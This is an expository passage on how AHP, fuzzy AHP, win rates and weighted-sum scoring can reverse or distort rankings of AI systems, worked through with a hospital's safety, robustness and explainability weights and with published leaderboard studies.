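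But the result now depends on the order in which the systems were added. D ranks first if it is added late, but if it is included from the start, it ranks third and A ranks first. Evaluators who use this rule should therefore publish the reference scores and keep them unchanged, which in effect turns the ideal mode into a fixed scale.

Two other remedies change the calculation more. Schoner and Wedley's referenced AHP, from 1989, adjusts the weights whenever a system is added or removed. When the copy of B is added, the equal weights become 0.412, 0.247 and 0.340, in proportion to the growth of the three sums, and B leads again by 0.320 to 0.307. However, the weights are no longer the ones the experts gave.

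Multiplicative AHP raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. Dividing an indicator's scores by any number then changes every product by the same factor, so the order can't change. In Belton and Gear's example, B's product is 4.33 and A's is 4.16, whether or not the copy or D is included.

Saaty and colleagues call the multiplicative version absurd because a low score on a minor indicator can produce a larger number than a higher score on a major one. For example, 0.5 to the power 0.1 is 0.93, while 0.6 to the power 0.9 is 0.63. This isn't a serious problem, since the method compares one system's safety only with another's safety, never with explainability. Their stronger objection is that when indicators share a unit, as a house's price and its remodelling costs do, the correct total is a sum, which multiplying doesn't give.

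### Adding or dropping an indicator

Even on a fixed scale, a ranking can change when the list of indicators changes. Removing an indicator can affect the order even if all the systems score the same on it. Evaluators have an obvious reason to remove a test once every leading model gets nearly full marks on it.

Suppose the hospital divides safety into refusals and privacy, with overall weights of 0.486 and 0.162 as before. System A scores 0.6 on refusals, B scores 0.8, and both score 0.7 on privacy. With their usual scores on robustness and explainability, A leads by 0.710 to 0.701. The analyst then drops privacy because both systems score the same on it. Refusals now carry safety's full weight of 0.648, and B leads by 0.717 to 0.693.

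*The Rank Reversal Problem in Multi-Criteria Decision Making* (Aires and Ferreira, 2018) traces this objection to a 2002 article by Finan and Hurley. It also reports a remedy, which is to increase the remaining weights proportionally. The hospital's weights would become 0.580 for refusals, 0.274 for robustness and 0.146 for explainability, and A would keep its lead. Saaty and colleagues would keep the indicator and give every system a zero on it, which also preserves the order. Both solutions are easy, but they require the analyst to notice the problem.

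Adding an indicator can reverse the ranking even without subgroups. Suppose the hospital adds running cost to its original three indicators, and both systems score 0.5 on it. The expert rates safety 2 against cost, robustness 2 against cost, and explainability equal to cost. The geometric mean method gives weights of 0.500 for safety, 0.229 for robustness, 0.120 for explainability and 0.151 for cost. System A now leads by 0.678 to 0.673, although the two systems cost the same.

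The new answers caused this by contradicting an old one. Rating safety and robustness the same against cost implies they are equally important, but the expert had rated safety 3 against robustness. The method averages the two opinions, and safety falls from 2.8 times the weight of robustness to 2.2 times. The matrix has a CR of about 0.05, so the usual check wouldn't flag it. Saaty and colleagues say that adding an indicator creates a new decision, which may have a different result. That is reasonable if the indicator matters to the choice, but here it only changed the other indicators' weights.

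### Reversals with fuzzy judgements

Fuzzy numbers don't remove any of these reversals. If experts compare the systems in pairs, Buckley's method still divides by a total that includes every system. *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (Mazurek and Calvo, 2025) cites work by Arbel and Vargas showing that reversal also occurs when the judgements are ranges.

Extent analysis causes its own kind of rank reversal, because of the zero scores described earlier. Suppose experts compare two systems on safety and rate the first a 2 against the second. On the narrow scale, extent analysis gives them scores of 0.692 and 0.308. The experts then add a much safer third system, which they rate 5 against the first and 9 against the second. Its triangle doesn't overlap with either of the other two, so the first and second systems both score 0.

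Here, adding a system eliminates the gap between the two existing systems on that indicator, whereas in the distributive mode it only narrows the gap and leaves the same system ahead. If the first system's overall lead depended on its safety score, it loses that lead to the second, even though the experts still consider the first safer.

Mazurek and Calvo describe a reversal caused by changing the number assigned to a verbal judgement, with no system or indicator added. NASA had asked astronauts to compare the importance of 20 features of a planned lunar space station, two at a time. The astronauts could answer only "more important", "less important" or "equal", and the analysts chose to count "more important" as a 2. Mazurek and Calvo took six of the features and tried other numbers. With a 2, trash removal had a slightly higher eigenvector weight than a room table, 0.163 to 0.162. With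 a 6, the table had the higher weight, 0.147 to 0.137.

The geometric mean method gave these two features equal weights every time. Mazurek and Calvo prove that raising every judgement to the same power never reverses the order of this method's weights, because it raises the row means to that power too. The published weights for the 6 imply a consistency ratio (CR) of about 0.6, so an analyst should have rejected that matrix anyway, which makes the eigenvector method's failure less alarming than it looks.

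The proof also covers only the order of the weights. The order of the systems can still depend on the numbers assigned to the words, as it did for the hospital when the scale ran from 1 to 5.

### Is rank reversal a defect?

Aires and Ferreira reviewed 130 articles on rank reversal from 1980 to 2015, 99 of them about AHP, and described the debate as long and unresolved. Saaty and Vargas answered Belton and Gear in 1984 by showing that dividing by the best score could also reverse a ranking. Belton and Gear replied that Saaty and Vargas had misread their proposal, in which the weights were also supposed to change. In 1990 the decision analyst James Dyer treated the reversals as violations of the independence of irrelevant alternatives. He wanted the weights and the scores to refer to the same range of options.

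Saaty and colleagues argue that rank should sometimes change. They borrow a story about a woman who is choosing between two hats and leans towards the first. When the sales clerk finds another hat identical to the first, she buys the second instead because she doesn't want to meet someone wearing the same one. They recommend the distributive mode when being unique is part of an option's value and the ideal mode when it isn't. They say the two modes usually give the same result, except when there are copies or near copies.

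Schoner accepts that a new option can justify a new ranking if it brings information. In one of his examples, a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant orders steak because he doesn't trust the chef with salmon. He hears that the kitchen also serves frogs' legs, decides that the chef must be good, and switches to salmon. If the frogs' legs run out, he still wants the salmon. In Belton and Gear's example, the old ranking returns as soon as the copy is removed, so the copy brought no information.

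He also answers the argument about uniqueness by saying that if scarcity matters, the analyst should add it as an indicator and score it. Otherwise the division determines the size of its effect, regardless of how much anyone cares about it. It is also not always clear what counts as a copy. Someone who prefers tennis to golf might find that hiking scores the same as tennis for enjoyment and exercise. Adding hiking to the list could then put golf first, although this person would still prefer either tennis or hiking to golf.

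*Some Comments on Saaty's AHP* argues that reversal doesn't invalidate the method, but that users have to identify the situations that suit it. By that standard, the distributive mode doesn't suit the evaluation of AI systems. A hospital, for example, has no reason to rate a chatbot lower because a similar one exists. It might want a backup that fails in different ways from its main system, but it could score that difference directly.

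### Near-duplicates and AI leaderboards

AI developers release many closely related models. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) shows part of a leaderboard on which MoMo-70B-lora-1.8.4-DPO and MoMo-70B-lora-1.8.5-DPO are both near the top. In Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025), a leaderboard for Arabic-language tasks, two of the four open-weight models in the top ten are versions of Qwen3.

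If a ranking divides each model's score on an indicator by the sum of all the models' scores, adding another version of a model puts models with the same strengths at a disadvantage to models with different ones. A developer could exploit this by publishing a lightly altered copy of a rival's open-weight model. Even without manipulation, the order would depend partly on how many versions each company released.

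Few AI leaderboards use AHP, but some use win rates, which have a similar weakness. A model's win rate is the share of head-to-head comparisons it wins across all tasks and opponents. Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine tasks in which two models tie on 10 wins each, ahead of a third with 7. A fourth model is then added, which loses to the second model on all nine tasks but beats the first on three. The second model now has 19 wins and the first has 16 (the paper prints 17), although neither model's results on any task have changed.

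They then looked for this effect in 11 real benchmarks that use win rates, covering language models, code and image generation. For each one, they kept the top fifth of the models and used an algorithm to choose weaker models to add that would disturb the order at the top as much as possible. In more than half of the benchmarks, some model moved by at least half the available places, which would be six places in a top group of 13. These results are close to worst cases, so they show how far the order could move rather than how far it usually does.

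Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, tested smaller changes. They used results for MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and ranked models by their average place on accuracy, speed and brevity, which gives the same order as win rates. For each subject, they took the 15 most accurate models and added one more model. In 44 of the 57 subjects, at least two of the original 15 changed order.

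In world history, for example, adding a version of Llama 2 that was less accurate than all 15 models moved Claude 3 Opus from third to fifth overall and put GPT-3.5 ahead of it. The added model was faster than Claude but slower than GPT-3.5, so Claude dropped one place on speed and GPT-3.5 kept its place. The figure of 44 includes swaps anywhere among the 15, so the leader did not necessarily change in all 44 subjects. The models are old, but the arithmetic works the same way for new ones.

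Reversals seem to be rarer when a ranking is based on many comparisons. *Better than Average* (2021) studied the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each system's strength from its head-to-head wins. Adding a third system can also change the order of two others under this model, but the researchers found no such case in their data with more than ten test items.

Gordienko and colleagues favour majority voting, in which one model beats another if it is better on most of the indicators. Adding a third model can't change which of the two wins, but the results can form a cycle. On the subject of formal logic, for example, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on speed and brevity. Across 4,731 combinations of models and subjects, voting on these three indicators gave a complete order in 3,825, or about 81%.

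Majority voting can also use weights, but it would work poorly with the hospital's weights. Safety has more than half of the total, so safety alone would decide every vote.

Averaging scores on a fixed scale, as *HELM Arabic* does, avoids cyclic rankings and prevents new models from changing the order of existing ones. The order still depends on how widely the scores spread on each task. Zhang and Hardt showed this by replacing some of a task's correct answers with random ones, which narrows the gaps between models without changing which is better. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averages six tasks, this could reverse the order of about 13% of model pairs even when every task kept at least half of its original answers.

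A leaderboard that uses win rates can also avoid rank reversal by measuring every model against the same fixed list of opponents. New models, including copies of existing ones, then can't change the order of the old ones. The choice of opponents still affects the ranking, but readers can see the list.

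## Whether fuzzy numbers improve the weights

An analyst who chooses fuzzy AHP over ordinary AHP also has to choose a spread for each judgement, an algorithm and a way to defuzzify the weights. Switching to fuzzy AHP changed the hospital's weight for safety from 0.648 to 0.637. The extra work is worthwhile if the new weights are more accurate, or if the hospital can learn something from them about the expert's doubts. Researchers have argued mostly about accuracy, and the evidence so far favours ordinary AHP, though by less than its inventor suggested.

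### Saaty and Tran's argument

Saaty, who invented AHP, and Tran, a specialist in fuzzy sets, argued that judgements on the 1–9 scale are already approximate. An expert who hesitates between 3 and 5 can answer 4, and nobody reads that 4 as an exact measurement. Saaty and Tran therefore thought that putting a spread around it adds complexity but no information.

They also argued that small changes in the judgements barely move the weights. Suppose the comparison matrix changes from A to A + ΔA. A result by the mathematician J. H. Wilkinson gives the approximate change in the principal eigenvector w₁:

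Δw₁ ≈ Σ wⱼ × (vⱼᵀ ΔA w₁)/[(λ₁ − λⱼ) vⱼᵀwⱼ]

The sum runs over the matrix's other eigenvalues λⱼ, and wⱼ and vⱼ are their right and left eigenvectors. The change is small if λ₁ is far from the other eigenvalues, because each term is divided by the difference between λ₁ and λⱼ. In a perfectly consistent matrix, λ₁ equals n and all the others are 0. Saaty and Tran concluded that the weights are stable if the expert compares only a few items of broadly similar importance.

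A small change in the weights can still change the decision. Changing the hospital expert's 3 to a 2 lowers the weight of safety by only 0.053, but that is enough to make system A win. The argument that small changes to the judgements make little difference also implies that fuzzy numbers with small spreads can't do much harm.

Saaty and Tran's remaining complaint was that no theorem shows that fuzzy judgements bring the weights closer to the true ones. They wrote that analysts add a spread to every judgement without asking the expert how sure she is. This fairly describes studies that copy a published scale. But Wilkinson's result shows only that judgements close to the true ratios produce weights close to the true weights, not that ordinary AHP is accurate.

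### Drinks, protein and shapes

Saaty and Tran tested accuracy using quantities with known values. In one example, an audience of about 30 people compared how much of each of seven drinks Americans consume and agreed on each judgement.

| Drink | Actual share | Ordinary AHP | Fuzzy version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 0.330 | 0.327 | 0.358 |
| Coffee | 0.180 | 0.177 | 0.198 |
| Soft drinks | 0.180 | 0.190 | 0.165 |
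| Milk | 0.140 | 0.129 | 0.123 |
| Beer | 0.120 | 0.116 | 0.107 |
| Tea | 0.040 | 0.042 | 0.033 |
| Wine | 0.010 | 0.019 | 0.016 |
| Sum of errors | | 0.042 | 0.104 |

The fuzzy version was closer to the actual share only in the wine example. The other examples compared the protein in seven foods and the areas of five shapes. Saaty and Tran ran the fuzzy version twice for the shapes, with different ranges.

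| Example | Inconsistency, ordinary | Inconsistency, fuzzy | Sum of errors, ordinary | Sum of errors, fuzzy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drinks | 0.022 | 0.017 | 0.042 | 0.104 |
| Protein | 0.028 | 0.018 | 0.103 | 0.167 |
| Shapes, first run | 0.631 | 0.467 | 0.172 | 0.183 |
| Shapes, second run | 0.631 | 0.361 | 0.172 | 0.244 |

The fuzzy version of AHP made the judgements more consistent every time, but it made the weights less accurate. It also ranked fish above steak for protein, although steak has more and ordinary AHP had ranked them correctly.

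These results are less convincing because the fuzzy version doesn't resemble the methods people use. Saaty and Tran simulated many sets of single numbers from the fuzzy ranges, chose one set as the best, and calculated its eigenvector, instead of calculating fuzzy weights and defuzzifying them. In the chosen set for the drinks, the rating of water against wine was 27.8, while the audience had given 9.

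The ranges for the shapes are even stranger. The judge had rated the triangle at 1/6 the size of the square. On the narrow scale described earlier, that would become (1/7, 1/6, 1/5), but Saaty and Tran used (0.001, 0.167, 1.167), a range that runs from a thousandth of the square's size to larger than the square. In the second run they also moved the peak from 1/6 to 0.8, which is a different judgement.

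Buckley's method is a fairer test. The table below applies it to the same drinks and protein judgements, with the narrow scale and centroids. (The printed drinks matrix has both 2 and 3 for tea against wine, and these figures use 2.)

| Method | Drinks, sum of errors | Protein, sum of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvector | 0.042 | 0.103 |
| Geometric mean | 0.042 | 0.089 |
| Buckley's method | 0.049 | 0.095 |
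| Saaty and Tran's fuzzy version | 0.104 | 0.167 |

Buckley's method avoids most of the loss of accuracy. It is slightly less accurate than the ordinary geometric mean in both examples, but for protein it is more accurate than Saaty's eigenvector method, and it ranks steak above fish.

Saaty and Tran concluded that "one should never use fuzzy arithmetic on AHP judgment matrices". Elsewhere they say only that fuzzy numbers are inadvisable until somebody states when such numbers work. Their three examples can support this weaker claim, but not a blanket rule against fuzzy arithmetic.

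Ramík and Korviny argued the opposite, that fuzzy AHP can't be worse than ordinary AHP, because ordinary AHP is the special case in which every spread is zero. *On Consistency in AHP and Fuzzy AHP* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2017) reports this argument without endorsing it. The argument would hold if analysts could always find the best spread, but they choose the spread without knowing the right answer. For the drinks, a spread of 1 gave worse weights than a spread of 0.

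### Zhü's objections and the reply

In *Fuzzy analytic hierarchy process: Fallacy of the popular methods*, Zhü (2014) argued that the definition of fuzzy numbers and the rules for calculating with them conflict with both fuzzy set theory and the principles of AHP. Zhü added that fuzzy AHP has no generally accepted way to rank fuzzy numbers and no way to check whether the results are valid.

In *A note on the paper 'Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process'*, Fedrizzi and Krejčí (2015) replied that Zhü's evidence was "very poor" and was far from proving a fallacy. In *MCDM methods based on pairwise comparison matrices and their fuzzy extension*, Krejčí (2018) added that Zhü had mostly misread other researchers and rejected established parts of fuzzy set theory, but she accepted that some of the problems were real. The objections differ a good deal in strength.

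The objection to the definition is weak because Zadeh required only a function that gives each value a degree of membership between 0 and 1, and a triangular fuzzy number has one. Some published triangles, such as (1, 1, 3) for "equal", are poor choices, but they still meet his definition.

Zhü's objection to the arithmetic is much stronger. In AHP, multiplying a judgement by the judgement for the same pair in reverse order should give exactly 1, and Liu and colleagues confirm that this does not hold when the judgements are ranges.

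Fedrizzi and Krejčí solve the problem with constrained arithmetic, the method that narrowed the hospital's ranges earlier, but Krejčí had found only one previous paper that used it for fuzzy comparison matrices. The objection therefore still applies to most fuzzy AHP studies.

Krejčí also concedes that with many fuzzy methods the result depends on the order in which the analyst lists the items. One consistency test for ranges forms one matrix from the lower limits above the diagonal and another from the upper limits, and requires both to be consistent. Suppose an expert says that safety is 1 to 2 times as important as robustness, robustness 1 to 2 times as important as explainability, and safety 1 to 4 times as important as explainability. With safety listed first, her judgements pass, since 1 × 1 = 1 and 2 × 2 = 4. With robustness listed first, the first comparison becomes 1/2 to 1. The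 same judgements then fail, because the lower limits imply 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 for robustness against explainability, but she gave 1.

Zhü was also right that no rule for ranking fuzzy numbers is generally accepted. In the earlier example, whether privacy or fairness ranked first depended on the defuzzification rule. But the choice of rule usually matters only when two weights are close, and an analyst can try more than one.

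Ordinary AHP also lacks a validity check, since a low consistency ratio doesn't show that the judgements are right. Fuzzy numbers don't remove other faults of ordinary AHP either. *On the order of the preference intensities in fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (2008) proves that when fuzzy judgements are inconsistent, no method can guarantee that the weights preserve the order of the expert's preference strengths.

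### How much the weights change

Fuzzy numbers can't improve the weights much if they hardly change them. Chan, Sun and Chung calculated weights from the same matrix with the eigenvector method and with Buckley's fuzzy method. For the fuzzy method, they turned each judgement a into the triangle (a − β, a, a + β), where the half-width β was between 0 and 1. For the hospital, the absolute differences between the two sets of weights added up to 0.022.

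The tests covered every possible matrix with a CR below 0.10 for up to four items, and random samples of 100,000 to 2 million matrices for five to nine items. The table shows how often the summed difference exceeded 0.05.

| Items | Matrices tested | Half-width 0.5 | Half-width 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,105 | 0.2% | 30.0% |
| 4 | 873,257 | 1.7% | 43.0% |

Fuzzy numbers almost never change the weights noticeably when the half-width is 0.5. They often do at 0.9, mainly because of how the triangles treat equal importance. At 0.9, all 331 three-item matrices above the limit contain at least one "equally important" judgement, and the other 774 contain none.

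A judgment of "equal" with a half-width of 0.9 becomes (0.1, 1, 1.9), and its reciprocal is (0.53, 1, 10). The second indicator can therefore be up to ten times as important as the first, while the first can be at most 1.9 times as important as the second. If these are the only two indicators, Buckley's method gives them weights of 0.339 and 0.661, although the expert called them equal.

Fuzzy AHP has its largest effect when many indicators are about equally important. Chan, Sun and Chung suggest that it may be useful in such cases, but in their experiment the effect is a distortion. The same thing happens in their case study, in which Turkish Airlines was choosing business software. Ordinary and fuzzy AHP ranked the four criteria in the same order. The researchers then changed one judgement so that two criteria, references and adequacy, were equal to each other and had identical ratings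 against everything else. Ordinary AHP gave both a weight of 0.232. Fuzzy AHP gave references 0.215 and adequacy 0.263, although nothing in the judgements favours adequacy. The researchers describe this result as additional information for the decision-maker.

For four or more items, part of the difference arises because the eigenvector and the geometric mean can give different weights. This part remains when the half-width is 0, so the fuzzy numbers don't cause it.

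The paper also reports that the order of the indicators stayed the same in more than 90% of cases, but this result calls for caution. The accompanying table has overlapping rows, such as half-widths "0 to 0.8" and "0 to 0.9", and the percentage of cases with an unchanged order generally rises as the range widens, when it should fall.

The row counts add up to the overall total, so the researchers probably counted each matrix once, at the largest half-width that left its order unchanged. If so, 72.6% of the three-item matrices and 65.0% of the four-item ones kept their order at every half-width. The figure of over 90% would then include matrices whose order changed at larger half-widths.

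The column headed "CR" in the same table lists principal eigenvalues, which range from 3.00 to 4.18. For four items, 4.18 corresponds to a CR of only about 0.06. Chan, Sun and Chung treat a high value as a sign that the judgements are already fuzzy, which would make fuzzy numbers useless. But an expert can be sure of every answer and still contradict herself, so inconsistent judgements aren't necessarily vague.

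### Comparing both methods with true weights

Chan, Sun and Chung measured how much the results of ordinary and fuzzy AHP differed, but did not test which was right. In *Does fuzzification of pairwise comparisons in analytic hierarchy process add any value?*, Ahmed and Kılıç (2024) compared the performance of the two methods using simulations and experiments with people. Ordinary AHP generally gave significantly better results (P ≤ 0.05), though they thought some potential benefits of fuzzy AHP deserved further study.

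Ahmed had asked the same question in his doctoral thesis, which Kılıç supervised. After comparing nine fuzzy algorithms, he tested the best ones against ordinary algorithms on simulated matrices of the same sizes, again varying the spread and inconsistency. On the compatibility index, where 1 is a perfect fit, Buckley's method scored 0.016 worse on average than the eigenvector method, a small but statistically significant difference. In the earlier comparison, Chang's extent analysis had scored about 0.17 worse than Buckley's method.

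The index probably favours ordinary AHP, because it measures how well the weights reproduce single-number judgements, and ordinary AHP uses only those numbers. The experiments with people avoid this problem because Ahmed could check the weights against true values. Participants compared densities by eye in one experiment and masses in the other. From the simulations and experiments together, he concluded that the ordinary methods were significantly better.

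These are the best tests so far, and their results agree with the drinks example. The main contrary evidence is the JudgeBench study, in which fuzzy AHP beat ordinary AHP with all four language-model judges, though sometimes by only a few pairs of answers. Neither kind of test settles whether fuzzy numbers improve the weights for safety and explainability, because the hospital's expert may be uncertain about what she wants, whereas a person comparing two masses is uncertain about a fact.

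Ahmed did improve on ordinary AHP, with two simple procedures that adjust the numbers behind the verbal scale to each person. Both his simulations and his experiments showed significantly better results. This fits Ishizaka and Nguyen's finding that people mean different ratios by the same phrase. If one expert's "strong" means 3 and another's means 6, a triangular fuzzy number centred on 5 is in the wrong place for both, and widening it doesn't move the centre.

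### What a range can tell the hospital

Krejčí agrees with Saaty and Tran that making a precise judgement fuzzy is pointless. But she argues that when an expert is unsure, a single number leaves out part of what the expert knows. This is the best argument for fuzzy AHP, and it doesn't depend on the final weights being more accurate.

For the hospital, constrained arithmetic gave safety a weight between 0.558 and 0.710, and system B wins if that weight is above 0.6. If the analyst keeps only ratios with a membership degree of at least 0.5, the range narrows to 0.608–0.682, and B wins anywhere in it. System A can win only if at least one of the expert's ratios has a degree below about 0.41. The hospital could reasonably conclude that the expert's judgements favour B but don't rule out A.

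Defuzzifying removes all of this information about uncertainty. Suppose one panel gives safety a fuzzy weight of (0.60, 0.64, 0.68) and another gives it (0.44, 0.64, 0.84). Both have a centroid of 0.64, so using the centroid as the final weight puts B ahead by 0.02 in both cases. Yet B can't lose within the first range, while the second allows anything from a lead of 0.08 for A to a lead of 0.12 for B. A study that publishes only defuzzified weights leaves out the uncertainty it collected or assumed and carried through the calculation until the last step.

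Reporting the range avoids that loss, but it doesn't require fuzzy numbers. Liu and colleagues note that Saaty, with Luis Vargas, used intervals to express uncertain judgements. An analyst can also recalculate ordinary AHP with the expert's lowest and highest answers. Fuzzy numbers add degrees of membership within the range, but these are only as reliable as the spreads behind them. If the analyst copied the spreads from a published scale, the 0.41 depends on that scale as much as on the expert's doubts.

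Fuzzy judgements could also show which answers to trust when they conflict. Suppose the expert is almost certain of her 3 and her 2, which the analyst records as (2.9, 3, 3.1) and (1.9, 2, 2.1), but much less sure of her 5 for safety against explainability, recorded as (3, 5, 7). Her 3 and 2 together imply a 6 for that comparison. Buckley's method gives safety a weight 5.1 times that of explainability, because each row mean counts vague and precise judgements equally. Mikhailov's fuzzy programming, which chooses the weights that make the worst-fitting judgement fit as well as possible, gives 5.8. This is closer to the 6 implied by the answers she is surer of. Ordinary AHP can't make this adjustment unless the analyst adds separate weights for her confidence.

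Supporters also say that experts find it easier to answer in words than in numbers. That may be true, but Saaty's scale has had words since 1977. An expert who chooses "strong" from a list gives the same information whether the analyst converts it to 5 or to (4, 5, 6). She gives more only if the questionnaire lets her answer "between moderate and strong", or asks for the lowest and highest ratios she would accept. Asking for those ratios would add six numbers for the hospital's three indicators, and 90 for ten indicators.

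## What a single weighted score assumes about an AI system

Even if the hospital's experts agreed on every judgement, the total score could still mislead. Adding up weighted scores makes sense only if a strength on one indicator can make up for a weakness on another, the indicators measure separate things, and an indicator's importance doesn't depend on the scale of its scores. All three assumptions are doubtful for AI systems, and judging the indicators more carefully doesn't make them any sounder.

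### High accuracy can offset harmful answers

The ratio of two weights determines how much gain on one indicator offsets a loss on the other. With the first expert's weights of 0.648 for safety and 0.230 for robustness, a system that loses 0.1 on safety can offset the loss by gaining 0.28 on robustness. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to building country rankings written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, stresses that weights in a sum are trade-offs, not measures of importance. It applies this point to AHP too, although AHP asks experts which indicator is more important.

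Suppose the hospital adds accuracy as an indicator, measured by the share of medical questions a system answers correctly. It gives accuracy a weight of 0.4 and reduces the other weights in proportion. A new system, C, is very accurate but gives harmful answers to 60% of the questions in the safety test.

| | Weight | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.400 | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| Safety | 0.389 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
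| Robustness | 0.138 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Explainability | 0.073 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Weighted sum | | 0.710 | 0.738 |
| Weighted geometric mean | | 0.704 | 0.679 |

C has the higher weighted sum. Giving safety more weight would put B ahead here, but with any weight below 1, a system that fails on safety can still outrank a safer one. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves this with a system that scores 0 on the critical indicator and 1 on all the others. Its total is 1 minus the critical weight, so it outranks any system that scores below that total on every indicator. With the expert's original weights, the total is 0.352, so a system that failed every safety question would rank above one that scored 0.35 on everything. The paper concludes that a score may be used to rank systems already known to be acceptable, but shouldn't be used to decide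 which systems are acceptable.

### Thresholds and geometric means

The simplest protection is to set a minimum for each critical indicator and remove any system that falls below it before calculating totals. A UK government guide, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, has analysts drop any option that fails a minimum standard before they weigh up the rest. If the hospital required at least 0.7 for safety, it would reject both system C and system A, which scores 0.6, and the long argument over weights would have been unnecessary.

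Somebody still has to choose the threshold, and test scores are uncertain. In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) works through an invented case in which a law firm tests an AI research assistant. Good work elsewhere can't offset a citation that nobody can trace. Reynolds points out that even if the firm finds no such citation in 200 memos, the true rate could be as high as 1.5% at 95% confidence. The firm also sets a limit of 3% for memos with serious defects, and applies it to the upper end of the plausible range instead of the observed rate. A hospital could treat harmful answers in the same way.

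A weighted geometric mean, the rule behind multiplicative AHP, is less strict than a threshold. The OECD handbook compares a country that scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators with one that scores 6 on all four. Both average 6, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6. In the hospital's table, the geometric mean ranks B above C.

It makes harmful answers lower the score more, but doesn't rule them out. If C's safety score rose from 0.40 to 0.45, C would lead again by 0.711 to 0.704, while still giving harmful answers to more than half of the safety questions.

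Another difficulty is that a geometric mean is 0 if any score is 0. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, applied several kinds of mean to GPT-5's scores in ten areas of cognition. The arithmetic mean was 58%, the geometric mean was 16%, and the harmonic mean, which penalises low scores even more, was 0%. GPT-5 scored 0 for storing long-term memories, so the geometric mean was above 0 only because Fourati replaced zeros with a tiny positive number. A number a hundred times larger would have given about 25%. Fourati prefers to average the results over a range of means, which gives GPT-5 24%, but this still requires someone to choose the range.

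The hospital can defend a safety threshold more easily than a geometric mean, because staff can debate how many harmful answers are too many, but few could say what raising a safety score to the power of 0.389 means for patients.

### Qualities that count twice

Suppose half of the hospital's robustness score comes from hostile prompts that try to get harmful answers. Avoiding harmful answers then has a weight of 0.648 through safety and 0.115 through robustness. The total, 0.763, is more than the expert chose.

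Analysts often look for such overlaps by checking whether two indicators' scores are correlated. This can mislead, because separate qualities can rise together. In an example from the OECD handbook, the share of firms that use the internet and the share that have a website had a correlation of 0.88, and the handbook does not settle whether the two indicators measure the same thing.

With AI systems, correlation is an even weaker clue that tests overlap, because better models tend to do better at most things. Reynolds cites a study of 591 language models by Ilić and Gignac, who found a strong general factor behind the scores on 12 tests. Correlations also change over time: in a preliminary analysis of four benchmarks by Krakauer, also cited by Reynolds, one common factor accounted for 92% of the variation between models in 2023–2024, but only 64% once reasoning models arrived. An analyst who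 reduced the weights of correlated tests in 2024 would soon have had to do it again. Reading the test questions is a better way to find overlaps, and deleting the shared questions from one of the tests removes the overlap without new judgements.

Indicators can also depend on each other without overlapping. Explanations help staff to catch mistakes, so they are worth more in a system that is often wrong than in one that almost never is. A weighted sum can't represent this, because an extra 0.1 for explainability always adds the same amount to the total. It requires the trade-off between two indicators not to depend on the values of the others, which the handbook calls preference independence. The handbook describes this as a very strong condition and gives the example of air pollutants that together damage plants more than the sum of their separate effects.

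### The analytic network process

Saaty developed the analytic network process (ANP) for problems in which the items influence each other. Experts first compare the indicators as usual. Then, for each indicator, they compare how strongly the indicators contribute to it. The analyst enters the resulting weights as columns in a table called a supermatrix, scales each column to sum to 1, and repeatedly multiplies the table by itself until the values converge. The repeated multiplication accounts for indirect influences, such as when one indicator affects another through a third.

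If influences run only one step, a single multiplication is enough. For example, if the expert says that robustness contributes a third as much to safety as everything else combined, a quarter of safety's weight moves to robustness.

| | Original weight | Weight after allowing for influence |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.648 | 0.648 × 0.75 = 0.486 |
| Robustness | 0.230 | 0.230 + 0.648 × 0.25 = 0.392 |
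| Explainability | 0.122 | 0.122 |

System A now beats system B by 0.057, although the expert still puts safety first. She seems to have little reason to accept this result, because the safety test counts harmful answers directly and so already includes any harm that poor robustness causes. Moving weight to robustness rewards the cause as well as the effect, which is another form of double counting. ANP makes more sense when nobody can measure the effect.

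It also requires much more work from the experts. If every indicator might influence every other one, they have to complete a full comparison matrix for each indicator in addition to the original matrix. That takes 12 judgements instead of 3 for three indicators, 105 instead of 15 for six, and 495 instead of 45 for ten. The questions are also harder. Most people can say whether safety matters more than robustness, but fewer can say whether robustness contributes more to safety than explainability does, and by how much.

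### Importance depends on the scale

Suppose the analyst compares systems X and Y again using the full panel's weights, but rescales the safety and robustness scores so that the better system on each gets 1 and the worse one gets 0. She leaves the explainability scores unchanged because they are the same for both systems.

| | Weight | X, raw | Y, raw | X, rescaled | Y, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
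| Safety | 0.574 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 1 | 0 |
| Robustness | 0.296 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0 | 1 |
| Explainability | 0.130 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Total | | 0.702 | 0.715 | 0.639 | 0.361 |

With the same weights and test results, Y has the higher total on the raw scores, but X is well ahead on the rescaled ones. Rescaling multiplied the safety gap by 12.5 and the robustness gap by only 5. The analyst could have cancelled this out by multiplying each weight by the original gap. The weights would then have been 0.046 for safety and 0.059 for robustness, and Y would have stayed ahead.

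The raw scores also depend on which questions the testers include. Suppose the safety test has 100 questions, and the testers drop 50 easy ones that both systems pass. X's score falls from 80 out of 100 to 30 out of 50, or 0.60, and Y's falls from 72 out of 100 to 22 out of 50, or 0.44. The gap doubles to 0.16, and X wins on the weighted score by 0.033, although neither system has changed any of its answers.

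This kind of rescaling is common in AI evaluation and elsewhere. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) rescales the scores on each benchmark in the same way, then weights the benchmarks within each group equally. A 2-point gap between the best and worst models on one benchmark therefore counts as much as a 40-point gap on another in the same group.

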